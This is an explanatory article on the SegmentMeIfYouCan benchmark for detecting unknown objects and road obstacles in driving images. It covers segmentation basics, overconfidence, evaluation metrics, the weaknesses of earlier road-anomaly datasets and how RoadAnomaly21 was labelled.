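# The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark: how its anomaly and obstacle tracks were designed and what they fixed

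## Finding unknown objects in street images

SegmentMeIfYouCan is a public benchmark for software that interprets camera images for driving. It measures how well such software can mark objects that were absent from its training, such as a horse on a country road or a sofa that has fallen off a truck. Nine researchers from the University of Wuppertal, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich released it in 2021. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) said they created it because earlier test sets relied on synthetic images or had inconsistent labels. The anomaly track has 100 images, in which unknown objects may appear anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 327 images, and the task is to mark anything that lies on the road, whether its class is known or unknown. The organisers score only the road area in this track. They keep the test labels for both tracks private, and they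 score whole connected regions as well as single pixels.

### Semantic segmentation and the fixed list of classes

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list. The output is a map the same size as the image, with a class name in place of each pixel's colour. A neural network learns the task from images whose pixels people have labelled by hand.

For street scenes, such labels usually come from Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They recorded it from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, and picked 5,000 images for fine labelling, which took more than an hour and a half per image. They defined 30 classes and left the rare ones out of the evaluation, which reduced the list to 19. Eight cover people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle,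 car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven cover the surroundings: sky, terrain, vegetation, road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. SegmentMeIfYouCan takes these 19 "Cityscapes classes" as its list of known objects and defines an anomaly as an object that fits none of them, so a car in an unusual colour does not count.

Cityscapes has 19 training classes, and its annotators put things outside them, such as animals, chairs, luggage and movable trash bins, into a group of labels called void. The group also includes mountains, street lights and anything too unclear to name. Training ignores void pixels, so a network's wrong predictions there are not penalized and it learns nothing from them. For example, a woman on horseback is labeled "rider", but her horse is an animal and therefore void.

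What happens when the trained network meets a horse follows from its last layer. For each pixel, that layer produces 19 raw numbers $f_1, \dots, f_{19}$, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{19} e^{f_k}}$$

The 19 probabilities add up to one, and each pixel receives the class with the highest probability. Because there is no output for "none of these", every pixel of the horse receives a known class, and different parts of the animal may receive different ones. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tiger that a then state-of-the-art network labelled "person" with high confidence. Small objects can also disappear from the label map, as *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) showed for items lying on the road.

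Newer networks with a fixed list of classes have the same limit. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, report that such models still misclassify or overlook unknown objects on the road. Open-vocabulary models, which match image regions to words, can take on new classes without retraining. However, *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) points out that they must be given a fixed vocabulary when they run, and nobody can list in advance everything that might fall onto a road.

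### Why the wrong label can look certain

The forced choice does more harm because networks often assign a high probability to one class even when the object is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute part of the problem to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small differences in the raw numbers into large differences in probability. If the raw number for "person" is 2 higher than those for the other 18 classes, which are all equal, the probability of "person" is 29%. A lead of 4 gives 75%, and a lead of 6 gives 96%. The calculation includes no check that a person is there. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the digit it chose had an average probability of 91%.

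Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this for ReLU networks, a very common type. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw outputs are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region. The raw outputs there grow linearly with $\alpha$, each class at its own rate, so the lead of the fastest-growing class increases without bound and its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so, as Hein and colleagues note, it does not directly apply to images. For street scenes, the evidence of overconfidence comes from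 observed failures like the tiger.

A network's confidence can still help to detect anomalies, because a detector only needs to rank unfamiliar things apart from familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a network on ten classes of small photographs and then showed it pictures of unrelated scenes. It gave its chosen class an average probability of 72%, far too high for pictures that belonged to none of the ten. But when they compared a familiar picture with an unfamiliar one, the familiar one had the higher probability about 95% of the time.

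### Anomaly scores and thresholds

An anomaly detector takes an image and returns one number for each pixel, the anomaly score, which should be higher where the detector suspects an anomaly or obstacle. The simplest detector reuses the softmax probabilities. For pixel $z$ of image $x$, the score is

$$s_z(x) = 1 - \max_c \, p_c(z)$$

where $p_c(z)$ is the probability of class $c$ at that pixel. If the network gives a horse pixel a 75% probability of being "person", the score is 0.25. If it gives 96%, the score is 0.04, which may be no higher than the score of plain asphalt, and the horse goes unnoticed. Lis and colleagues observed in 2019 that in driving scenes the uncertain regions tended not to coincide with the unknown objects at all. Their own detector took another route: it redrew the photograph from the predicted label map and gave high scores where the redrawn picture differed in a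 meaningful way from the original. However a detector arrives at its scores, the output has the same form, which is what allows one benchmark to compare very different methods.

To decide from a map of scores what a car should avoid, one picks a threshold $\delta$ and flags every pixel whose score exceeds it. The flagged pixels form a binary mask. With a low threshold, the mask covers most unknown objects but also a good deal of harmless road. Raising the threshold removes the road from the mask but begins to remove objects too.

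### Ground truth and void

Researchers judge a mask by comparing it with the ground truth, which is a set of human-drawn labels marking where the anomalies are. These labels are slightly unreliable. When Cordts and colleagues had different annotators label 30 Cityscapes images twice, the two versions agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after excluding those that either annotator had marked void.

SegmentMeIfYouCan's ground truth has three labels: anomaly (or obstacle), not anomaly (or not obstacle), and void. Scoring skips void pixels, so flagging them doesn't affect a detector's score. One image on the project's summary page, *Segment Me If You Can*, shows a horse-drawn carriage. The annotators labelled the carriage and its horses as the anomaly. They labelled the parasols and a chair in the background as void, along with the gaps in the carriage through which the street is visible.

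"Void" has a different meaning in Cityscapes than in SegmentMeIfYouCan, which can confuse people who use both datasets. In Cityscapes, a horse is void because it has no class of its own. In the anomaly track, a horse is an object the detector should find, and void marks pixels that the organisers leave out of the evaluation. In the obstacle track, everything outside the road is void. The region of interest is the part of the image that is not void, which in this track is the road and the objects on it.

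### Precision, recall, AuPRC and FPR95

Let $Y_1$ be the set of truly anomalous pixels in the test images and $Y_0$ the set of normal ones, with void pixels in neither. Let $\hat{Y}(\delta)$ be the pixels outside void that a detector flags at threshold $\delta$. Two fractions then describe the mask:

$$\text{precision}(\delta) = \frac{|Y_1 \cap \hat{Y}(\delta)|}{|\hat{Y}(\delta)|}, \qquad \text{recall}(\delta) = \frac{|Y_1 \cap \hat{Y}(\delta)|}{|Y_1|}$$

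Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. Both are computed over the pixels of all test images together. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) contrasts this with computing a value for each image and then averaging.

Both numbers change with the threshold, and a comparison of detectors should not hang on one lucky setting. The benchmark's main pixel-level measure is therefore the area under the precision-recall curve, or AuPRC. One moves $\delta$ through all its values, plots precision against recall, and measures the area below the curve:

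$$\text{AuPRC} = \int \text{precision}(\delta) \; d\,\text{recall}(\delta)$$

A perfect detector reaches 100% on this measure, which many papers call average precision (AP). Only the order of a detector's scores matters, so AP can compare a detector with scores between 0 and 1 to one whose scores run into the thousands.

An older alternative, the ROC curve, plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of normal pixels that a detector wrongly flags. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that this curve can mislead when one class is rare, and in street images the class of interest is very rare. Of every 100,000 pixels in the obstacle track, about 120 belong to obstacles and 39,080 to free road; the rest are void. A detector that finds 95% of the obstacle pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the road would flag 114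 pixels correctly and about 391 wrongly. Despite the low false positive rate, its precision would be below 23%.

Rarity also affects how to read an AuPRC. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that a detector that guesses at random scores roughly the share of positives in the data. That is about 14% in the anomaly track, where the objects are large, and about 0.3% in the obstacle track, based on the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues publish. An AuPRC of 20% would therefore be close to guessing in the anomaly track but far above it in the obstacle track.

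The second pixel-level measure looks at the cost of missing very little. FPR95 is the lowest false positive rate at which a detector still finds at least 95% of the anomalous pixels:

$$\text{FPR}_{95} = \min_{\delta} \left\{ \frac{|\hat{Y}(\delta) \cap Y_0|}{|Y_0|} \; : \; \text{recall}(\delta) \ge 0.95 \right\}$$

A lower FPR95 is better. Chan and colleagues include it for safety, because average precision, which averages over all thresholds, may understate the danger of a car overlooking obstacles. *SAFe* (2026) still uses both metrics to evaluate its detectors on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, and trains those detectors on the same 19 Cityscapes classes.

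Some comparisons need an actual mask, and for these the benchmark supplies a default threshold. It is the value of $\delta$ with the highest pixel-level F1 score, which balances precision and recall:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \; \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}(\delta) \cdot \text{recall}(\delta)}{\text{precision}(\delta) + \text{recall}(\delta)}$$

Precision and recall depend on the ground truth, so only someone with the labels can compute this threshold. A car on the road would need a threshold set beforehand. Participants may also submit masks produced in some other way.

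### How pixel counts can mislead

Consider an invented scene with six unknown objects: one horse that covers 50,000 pixels, and five boxes of 100 pixels each, a patch of ten by ten. The ground truth holds 50,500 anomalous pixels. A detector that marks the horse perfectly and misses every box has a recall of

$$\frac{50{,}000}{50{,}500} \approx 99\%$$

and a precision of 100%, although it has missed five of the six objects. AuPRC does not expose the failure. If the horse's pixels have the highest scores in the image, the area under the curve is at least 99%, however low the boxes rank. FPR95 comes out even better, at a perfect 0%, because the horse alone carries recall past 95% before the detector has flagged a single normal pixel. A second detector that finds all five boxes and misses the horse would have a recall of 1%.

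Large anomalies also dominate the scores on real test images. In the anomaly track, the anomalous share of an image ranges from 0.5% to 40%, and since the measures pool all pixels, one image at the upper end counts as much as 80 at the lower end. In 2016, Cordts and colleagues noted a similar bias toward large objects in the standard Cityscapes measure and added a score that gives more weight to the pixels of objects that are small for their class. This works for cars and pedestrians, which have a typical size, but an unknown object can be a horse or a box, so the category hardly has a typical size.

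Small objects such as the boxes may matter as much to a driver as large ones such as the horse. Chan and colleagues therefore also group connected pixels of the same label into components and score these regardless of size. sIoU measures how well the detector covers each true region, PPV measures how much of each predicted region is truly anomalous, and an F1 score counts hits and errors by region.

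## Road anomaly tests from 2016 to 2020 and their weaknesses

Between 2016 and 2020, six research groups published test sets for unusual objects or scenes in driving images. SegmentMeIfYouCan grew partly out of them, because two of its lead authors, Krzysztof Lis and Hermann Blum, had each led work on an earlier one. Some groups wanted to find lost cargo on the road, while others wanted to know whether a network becomes less certain when shown something unfamiliar. Several of the faults critics later found arose when people used a test for a purpose its makers had not intended.

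### Staged obstacles on real streets

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first public dataset devoted to lost cargo. Engineers at the carmaker Daimler and their university colleagues filmed objects such as a pallet, a tyre and a toy car on streets in the Stuttgart area. They used a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions so that software can work out distances. They recorded 112 video sequences in 13 street settings and labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. In each of these frames they outlined the obstacles finely and the free road coarsely, and left everything else unlabelled.

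The test set has 61 sequences with 35 different objects. Only nine of those objects are absent from the training sequences, so a detector may train on most of the objects it is tested on. An obstacle in this dataset is anything hazardous to the car, whatever its class, except objects lower than 5 cm, such as a flat piece of wood. Children and bicycles are therefore included, and *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists humans as one of the dataset's five groups of objects. Anyone can download the images and labels for non-commercial use.

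Pinggera and colleagues scored detectors in two ways. The first was a pixel-level ROC curve, for which they counted false positives only on the labelled free road. They noted that this curve favours objects that cover large areas, and so added a score for each object:

$$\text{iInt} = \frac{\text{pixels of the object that the detector finds}}{\text{all pixels of the object}}$$

Every object counts equally, whatever its size. In the invented scene with one horse and five boxes, a detector that marks the horse but misses the boxes would average 1/6, or about 17%, although its pixel-level recall is 99%. They plotted this score against the number of false alarms per frame. Their software divides obstacles into narrow upright segments called Stixels, and a Stixel counts as a false alarm if more than half of it lies on free road. The score therefore depends on one type of output, and *Perception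 Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* calls it very method-specific.

### Whole images that do not belong on a road

*WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) deals mainly with difficult conditions. It contains dashcam frames from all over the world, with visual hazards marked so that users can trace a failure to its cause. According to *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* (2018), it had 70 validation and 156 test images at launch, in ten groups of hazards such as blur, lens distortion and windscreen reflections. The labels follow the Cityscapes classes.

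WildDash tests anomalies with a set of negative images, which come from outside driving, for instance from a beach. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) count fifteen of them in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. The scoring skips void pixels in ordinary WildDash images, but in negative images it accepts void as a correct answer, as well as the exact class if the pixel shows one. A network therefore loses points for labelling sand as road but not for labelling it as void.

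WildDash kept its test labels private from the start and had a test server and a public leaderboard. *MSeg* (2021) used them to evaluate a model trained without any WildDash images. The WildDash 2 leaderboard still has a separate column for the negative images. But none of these images shows an unknown object in an otherwise normal street, so a detector could do well on them by judging each image as a whole, without being able to locate anything. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) therefore describes WildDash as a precursor of the later anomaly datasets.

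### Web photographs and pasted objects

Two more tests appeared in April 2019. Lis and colleagues had evaluated their detector on Lost and Found, but thought the dataset had too few objects and its scenes were too uniform. So they searched the web for photographs of animals, rocks, lost tyres, trash cans and construction equipment on or near roads. Their dataset, RoadAnomaly, has 60 images, all scaled to 1280 by 720 pixels. They outlined the objects by hand, using a program that refines rough outlines, and compared detectors by the area under the pixel-level ROC curve. They said they would publish the images and labels.

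Blum and colleagues designed Fishyscapes to address a problem that affects any fully public test. If both the normal images and the anomalous inputs can be downloaded, a classifier can score well by learning to tell those two sets apart, even if it would fail on any other object. Its score could then match that of a method that detects anything unlike the normal images, which is the goal. Blum and colleagues therefore published only small validation sets for tuning and kept larger test sets hidden. Participants submitted their detectors as programs. The organisers ran these programs on the hidden images, ranked the detectors by average precision, and also reported FPR95.

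The benchmark has three parts:

- **Fishyscapes Static** consists of Cityscapes images with pasted objects from twelve classes of Pascal VOC, a general photo collection. The classes include cows, sofas and aeroplanes. There are 30 public validation images and 1,000 hidden test images.
- **Fishyscapes Web** uses the same method with objects recently uploaded to the internet. The organisers planned a new version every three months, so that each entry would face objects that nobody could have collected when it was submitted.
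- **Fishyscapes Lost & Found** consists of real frames from the 2016 dataset, with new labels.

The pasted objects have random sizes and positions, although mammals are more likely to appear in the lower half of the image and aeroplanes in the upper half. The colours and edges of each object were adjusted to match its surroundings. Some images also have artificial fog, which prevents cheating by comparing the image with the Cityscapes original to find the object.

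The Lost & Found part required more manual work. The 2016 labels covered only the obstacles and the road, so the team labelled the rest of each image with Cityscapes classes or as void. They left out sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, kept fewer frames from repetitive video and dropped frames without an object. This left 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images, with the two sets taken from different locations.

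### Simulated objects and withheld classes

Later the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues objected to pasting objects into street images. A pasted object may face an unnatural way or be lit from a different side than the street around it. Software that detects doctored photographs can find such traces, so an anomaly detector that scores well might be reacting to them. Their own benchmark, CAOS, has one part with simulated images and one with real images.

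StreetHazards, the simulated part, uses 250 three-dimensional models placed in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scene was rendered again with the object in it so that the object's lighting and orientation match the scene. The models include kangaroos, refrigerators, pirate ships and a space shuttle. Three virtual towns provide 5,125 training images without anomalies, a fourth provides 1,031 for validation, and two more provide the 1,500 test images. The team warned that an object's size and place may be unrealistic.

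BDD-Anomaly, the part with real images, reuses 8,000 labelled images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and treats three of its 18 classes (motorcycle, train and bicycle) as anomalies. The 810 images that contain at least one of these classes form the test set, leaving 6,280 for training and 910 for validation. The test works only if a network trains on this reduced set, because otherwise it has already learned the supposed anomalies.

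CAOS uses only pixel-level metrics: the area under the ROC curve, AuPRC and FPR95. Hendrycks and colleagues computed each metric for each image separately and averaged the results, because the pixels of all the images did not fit into memory together. Their numbers are therefore not directly comparable with scores that pool the pixels of a whole test set. They published both datasets with their labels.

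### Bricks and stones on Indian roads

The last of the six again covers small obstacles on the road. For *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation* (2020), Singh, Kamireddypalli and colleagues, from a robotics group in Hyderabad, drove an electric car with a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. They labelled 2,927 images from 15 sequences as road, small obstacle or off-road. The obstacles include stones, bricks, plastic and dogs. They used different roads and obstacles for training, validation and testing, and made the test sequences the hardest, with more turns, shadows and partly hidden objects.

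They counted an object as a small obstacle only if its longest side was shorter than the diameter of a car wheel, about 21 inches (53 cm). Everything else that was not road went into the off-road class, including cars and pedestrians, so a sofa in the middle of the lane would be labeled off-road. Besides pixel-level measures, they reported the share of obstacles that a detector finds and the share of its detections that touch no real obstacle.

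### Image counts and how far they agree

Chan and colleagues compared four of these real-image test sets with their own. The table below lists their counts, including components (connected labelled regions), and the number of images each set's makers reported.

| Test set | Images (2021 count) | Images (makers' count) | Scenes | Anomaly types | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, test | 1,203 | 1,068 | 13 | 9 | 1,864 |
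| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 373 | 100 | 12 | 7 | 165 |
| BDD-Anomaly, test | 810 | 810 | 810 | 3 | 1,231 |
| Small Obstacle, test | 491 | 460 | 2 | 6 | 1,203 |

The Fishyscapes figure of 373 images is almost certainly a mix-up. Elsewhere in the same paper, Chan and colleagues say the validation set has 100 images, which agrees with Blum and colleagues. The 100 validation images and 275 hidden test images add up to 375, so the figure of 373 probably covers both sets. The 165 components belong to the 100 validation images.

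*Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) and other later papers use the figure of 1,203 for Lost and Found. The figure of 13 scenes matches the number of street settings in the whole 2016 dataset, but Pinggera and colleagues assigned only five of those to the test. The difference between nine types and 35 objects seems to come from how the objects were grouped, since removing children and bicycles reduces the nine types to seven. The reason for the 31 extra Small Obstacle images is unclear. Whichever figures are used, the tests contain many images but few kinds of object.

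### Known classes among the anomalies

A network trained on Cityscapes has learned to recognise people, so it may correctly label every pixel of a child in a Lost and Found image "person" with high confidence. Its anomaly score is then low, and the test counts the child as a missed obstacle. Labelling children as obstacles suited Pinggera and colleagues, who wanted to find anything a car might hit. It became a fault when others used the dataset to test for unknown objects. Chan and colleagues also found the labelling inconsistent, because the dataset counts children, but not other humans, as anomalies.

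SegmentMeIfYouCan uses a filtered version of the LostAndFound test set, called LostAndFound-NoKnown, which leaves out images with children, bicycles or invalid labels. It keeps 1,043 of the 1,203 images and 1,709 of the 1,864 components, with seven types of object in 12 scenes. Fishyscapes had removed children and bicycles two years earlier.

All the anomalous objects in BDD-Anomaly are motorcycles, trains or bicycles, which are Cityscapes classes, so filtering out known classes would leave nothing to detect. This was one reason Chan and colleagues ran no experiments on the dataset. StreetHazards has a milder form of the same problem. "Vehicle" is one of its training classes, yet the inserted models include fire trucks, dump trucks and trailers. It is hard to say why a network that has learned a general vehicle class should treat a fire truck as unknown.

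### Labelling errors

Some errors are omissions. Lis and colleagues had to exclude 17 Lost and Found test frames because the labels were missing. In another frame, their detector flagged a garbage bin that nobody had labelled, so a sensible detection counted as a false alarm. This can easily happen when people score the entire image using labels that cover only obstacles and free road. Lis and colleagues also reported results for the road area alone, though their reason was that one of the methods they compared is designed to reconstruct only road surface.

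Other labeling errors confuse one class with another. Chan and colleagues found ordinary objects in BDD-Anomaly labeled "train" or "bicycle", which turned them into anomalies. *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* reports that WildDash labels confuse terrain with vegetation and cars with trucks, and it therefore scores broader categories instead of single classes. Neither source reports how common such errors are, so their effect on the rankings is unknown.

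### Few objects and nearly identical frames

BDD-Anomaly has 810 images but only three anomalous classes. Hendrycks and colleagues count 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and 180 trains in BDD100K, so a good result mostly means that a detector can find bicycles and motorcycles. Fishyscapes Static takes its anomalous objects from twelve classes, but all its backgrounds come from Cityscapes.

Lost and Found and Small Obstacle are large because they take many frames from each video. The 1,068 Lost and Found test frames that Pinggera and colleagues report come from 61 sequences, about 17 each. In Small Obstacle, 460 frames come from only two sequences. Chan and colleagues show Lost and Found frames with the same obstacle on the same street at nearly the same distance. A detector that misses a grey stone in one such frame will probably miss it in the next, so 230 frames from one drive are much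 weaker evidence than 230 frames from different streets would be. Both datasets also show only clear weather.

BDD-Anomaly has varied backgrounds. Chan and colleagues count 810 scenes for its 810 images, recorded in clear weather, rain and snow and at night. They make the same complaint about this dataset, that its images are usually frames from single scenes, but their count does not support it. The dataset's weakness lies in its objects.

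### Pasted and simulated objects

Fishyscapes provided evidence that the quality of pasting affects the results. Between the March and June 2019 versions of the Web part, Blum and colleagues improved how they blended objects into the street, for example by adding motion blur. One version of their own detector fell from an average precision of 78.9% to 41.9%, while an existing method they ran for comparison rose from 52.1% to 54.7%. The objects were also new, so the blending may not explain the whole drop, but harder objects alone would probably have hurt both detectors. Blum and colleagues had foreseen such a problem and included the real Lost & Found images to identify methods that react to image editing.

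StreetHazards avoids the edges and false lighting of pasted objects, but its streets are artificial too. The road and buildings, as well as the anomaly, would differ from what a network trained on Cityscapes photographs had seen, so the dataset includes simulated training images. A good score therefore shows that a detector can find strange objects in a simulator, but does not establish that it can do so on real streets. Chan and colleagues consider synthetic data unrepresentative of real situations, though they acknowledge that Fishyscapes and CAOS both used it to make up for the small number of real anomalies. StreetHazards has 250 object models, far more than any of the real datasets offered.

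### Public labels and missing leaderboards

Anyone could download the test labels of Lost and Found, BDD-Anomaly and Small Obstacle, so researchers could tune a detector, even unintentionally, on the same objects they later reported results for. Fishyscapes and WildDash withheld their test labels, but the protection was weaker for the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. Its hidden images came from a dataset whose original obstacle labels had been public since 2016, and a participant willing to break the rules could have trained on those labels.

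When labels are public, each research group also runs its own evaluation, and groups can end up using different data under the same name. For example, *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a version of BDD-Anomaly with 810 test images, while *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes one with 361. The two papers' scores on BDD-Anomaly are therefore not directly comparable.

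A leaderboard run by the organisers prevents this. Chan and colleagues wrote that the only public leaderboard they had found was the one for Fishyscapes. This is true of tests for unknown objects within a street scene, though WildDash also had a leaderboard for ordinary segmentation and whole-image anomalies.

### Scores that count only pixels

RoadAnomaly, Fishyscapes and CAOS all relied on pixel-level measures, which favour large objects. CAOS reduces this bias by averaging over images, so that a train filling one image cannot outweigh the bicycles in all the others, but the bias remains within each image. The regions labelled as anomalies in BDD-Anomaly cover 0.55% of the image on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84%, so a few must be many times larger than the rest.

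The two obstacle datasets had object-level scores, but these had weaknesses. The score in Lost and Found depended on Stixels. Singh and colleagues used a more general rule for Small Obstacle, counting a detection if more than 20% of the predicted region's pixels lie on a real obstacle. A prediction of ten pixels inside a large stone passes this test, although it misses nearly all of the stone. Their rule for false alarms was also lenient, because it covered only predictions that touch no obstacle. If a detector marks a region of 1,000 pixels, with 50 on a brick and the rest on road, the 5% overlap is too small for a detection. But the region is not a false alarm either, so the 950 wrongly marked pixels do not raise the false-alarm rate.

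## The split into two tasks, and the track for anomalies anywhere in the scene

SegmentMeIfYouCan separates finding anything a car might hit from finding things a network has never learned, two tasks that researchers had mixed up when using Lost and Found. Each track has its own definition of what to find, its own images and its own ranking, and a team can enter a detector in only one track.

### Why the benchmark has two tasks

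Chan and colleagues wanted to advance research on unknown objects in general and to speed up work on safer automated driving. The anomaly track serves the first aim. A network cannot correctly label a kind of object that was missing from its training, which is a problem in many uses of computer vision. Chan and colleagues called the track independent of automated driving in the first version of their paper, dated April 2021. They dropped that phrase from the November version, which presents the track as a test of full street scenes.

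They also recognised that "missing from training" is hard to define. One difficulty is that objects such as dogs and baby strollers appear in the void regions of Cityscapes images. These regions have no label that counts in training, but the network still processes their pixels, so it is debatable whether a dog is new to the network. The November paper contains two definitions that give different answers. Its introduction counts as anomalous any object that "strictly cannot be seen in the Cityscapes data", which would rule out dogs. A later section counts any object that fits none of the class definitions, which would include them. The test labels follow the second definition, since most images in the track show animals. The void classifier, one of the detectors that Chan and colleagues tried, is even trained on Cityscapes void pixels as examples of unknown things.

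The other difficulty is that it is not always clear what belongs to a class. Chan and colleagues give the example of cars, vans and rickshaws. Vans are easier, because the Cityscapes definitions count a van with a continuous body as a car. Cordts and colleagues used such definitions to guide their annotators and check the labels, but they labelled mostly German cities, where rickshaws are rare. A motor rickshaw has an engine, a roof and a windscreen like a car, but three wheels and often no doors. Labelling it "car" is a much smaller error than labelling a tiger "person", and some people would not call it an error at all.

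These doubts hardly matter for driving. A car must avoid a rickshaw in its lane whatever the rickshaw's class, and it must avoid ordinary cars too. Chan and colleagues therefore added the obstacle task, in which a detector has to find everything on the road that the car cannot drive over, whether its class is known or unknown.

The obstacle task could not replace the anomaly task because it covers only the road. A deer on the grass verge is outside the obstacle task until it steps onto the asphalt, although a driver would want to know about it earlier. The anomaly task covers the deer in both places, but known objects such as a stationary car do not count as anomalies.

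### The same object under each definition

The table applies the two sets of rules to some invented cases.

| Object | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen box, surrounded by road | anomaly | obstacle |
| The same box on the pavement | anomaly, or void if it is a minor object | void |
| Rickshaw, surrounded by road | anomaly | obstacle |
| Car or child, surrounded by road | not anomaly | obstacle |
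| Horse in a field beside the road | anomaly | void |

A fallen box in the lane is easy to label because it fits no Cityscapes class and blocks the road. If the wind blows it onto the sidewalk, the obstacle track doesn't score it, and its label in the anomaly track depends on whether the annotators consider it important enough.

Annotators have to decide the rickshaw's class for the anomaly track, but for the obstacle track they need to know only that it stands on the road. Although Chan and colleagues used the rickshaw as an example of an unclear case, they also list it among the anomalous vehicles in their images, along with jet skis and carriages. A detector therefore loses points in the anomaly track if it gives a rickshaw a low anomaly score because the network confidently classifies it as a car.

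The two definitions differ most in the row with the car and the child, but the published test does not cover that case, because Chan and colleagues chose objects for the obstacle images that would all count as anomalies too.

### The 100 images of RoadAnomaly21

RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly track's dataset, extends the 2019 RoadAnomaly dataset. The team removed low-quality images and those without a clear road scene, corrected labelling mistakes, and added a void label. They also added 68 new images, bringing the total to 100.

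The team collected the pictures from the web between August 2019 and August 2021. EPFL says on its page for the 2019 dataset that it does not own the images and offers them for research only. For the new version, the team used public-domain or Creative Commons pictures and published a list of the creators. They cropped and resized every picture to 1280 by 720 or 2048 by 1024 pixels.

Each image shows a different scene and contains at least one anomaly. Chan and colleagues count 26 types of object, and they divide the images into groups:

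| What the anomalies in the image are | Images |
|---|---|
| Only animals | 59 |
| Only vehicles | 23 |
| Both animals and vehicles | 7 |
| Other objects, such as cones and tents | 11 |

Two thirds of the images contain animals, and 30 contain an unknown vehicle. The vehicles include rickshaws, jet skis, carriages and a tractor.

The labels mark 262 separate anomalous regions, or about 2.6 per image. The number of objects is different, because two overlapping sheep form one region, while a pole in front of a cow can split the cow into two regions. Some images contain many objects, such as the herd of sheep mentioned on the web page *Datasets*.

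Anomalies cover 13.83% of all pixels, normal surroundings cover 82.17%, and the remaining 4% is void. The anomalous regions range from 122 pixels, about the area of an 11 by 11 square, to 883,319 pixels. Many anomalies are small. In the April version of the labels, about half of the 259 regions were smaller than 13,600 pixels, or 1.5% of an image in the smaller format.

Images in the larger of the two formats have 2.3 times as many pixels as those in the smaller. The benchmark pools the pixels of all images to compute its pixel-level scores, so a horse that fills the same fraction of the picture counts more than twice as much in a larger image.

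### How the annotators label a scene

The November paper and the SegmentMeIfYouCan summary page together give the labelling rule. It works as follows for the picture of the horse-drawn carriage:

1. The annotators check whether a region fits the definition of one of the 19 Cityscapes classes. If it does, they label it "not anomaly". The street around the carriage is road, so it gets this label.
2. If a region fits none of the classes, they decide whether it belongs to the main unknown objects in the scene. The carriage and its horses do, so the annotators label them "anomaly".
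3. They label other unknown objects void. In this picture, these are some parasols and a chair in the background. Chan and colleagues also mention mountains, water and street lights.
4. They label gaps inside an anomaly void, such as the openings in the carriage.
5. If they cannot decide, they use void as well. This can happen when a scene looks so different from Cityscapes that it is unclear whether a class applies.

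At least three people then reviewed every labelled image.

The third step matters because a parasol is just as unknown to the network as a carriage. Suppose the carriage and horses cover 40,000 pixels, and three parasols and a chair cover 500 pixels each. One detector flags all of these objects, and another flags only the carriage and horses. If the annotators had labelled the parasols and chair "not anomaly", the first detector would have a precision of

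$$\frac{40{,}000}{42{,}000} \approx 95\%$$

even though everything it flagged was unknown. This is the fault that Lis and colleagues ran into when their detector found an unlabelled garbage bin in Lost and Found. If the annotators had labelled the small objects "anomaly", the second detector would have a pixel-level recall of 95%, but it would have found only one of five regions.

With the void label, both detectors get a perfect score. This is fair to the first detector, which no longer loses points for being right, but the score doesn't reflect that it found four more unknown objects than the second.

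### How the rule changed between April and November

In April 2021, Chan and colleagues described the void label differently. A region was void if it did not clearly fit any Cityscapes class and did not belong to the objects of interest, meaning the anomalies. Their examples were water, trash cans and street lights.

The November wording, also used in the version that Chan and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, reverses this. A region that does not clearly fit any Cityscapes class is now an anomaly, and void is the exception for objects that are not "the main anomalies of interest". The examples of void now include mountains but no longer include trash cans.

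The treatment of trash cans shows how unsettled the rule was. In 2019, Lis and colleagues searched for pictures of trash cans to use as anomalies. In April 2021, trash cans were an example of void. Under the November wording, a trash can is an anomaly unless an annotator decides that it is a minor object, and the paper does not settle whether it is one.

The new wording also lets the anomaly and void categories overlap. A region that "cannot be clearly assigned" to a class is an anomaly, while an ambiguous case is void. A rickshaw could be either, depending on whether one thinks it is clearly not a car or merely hard to classify.

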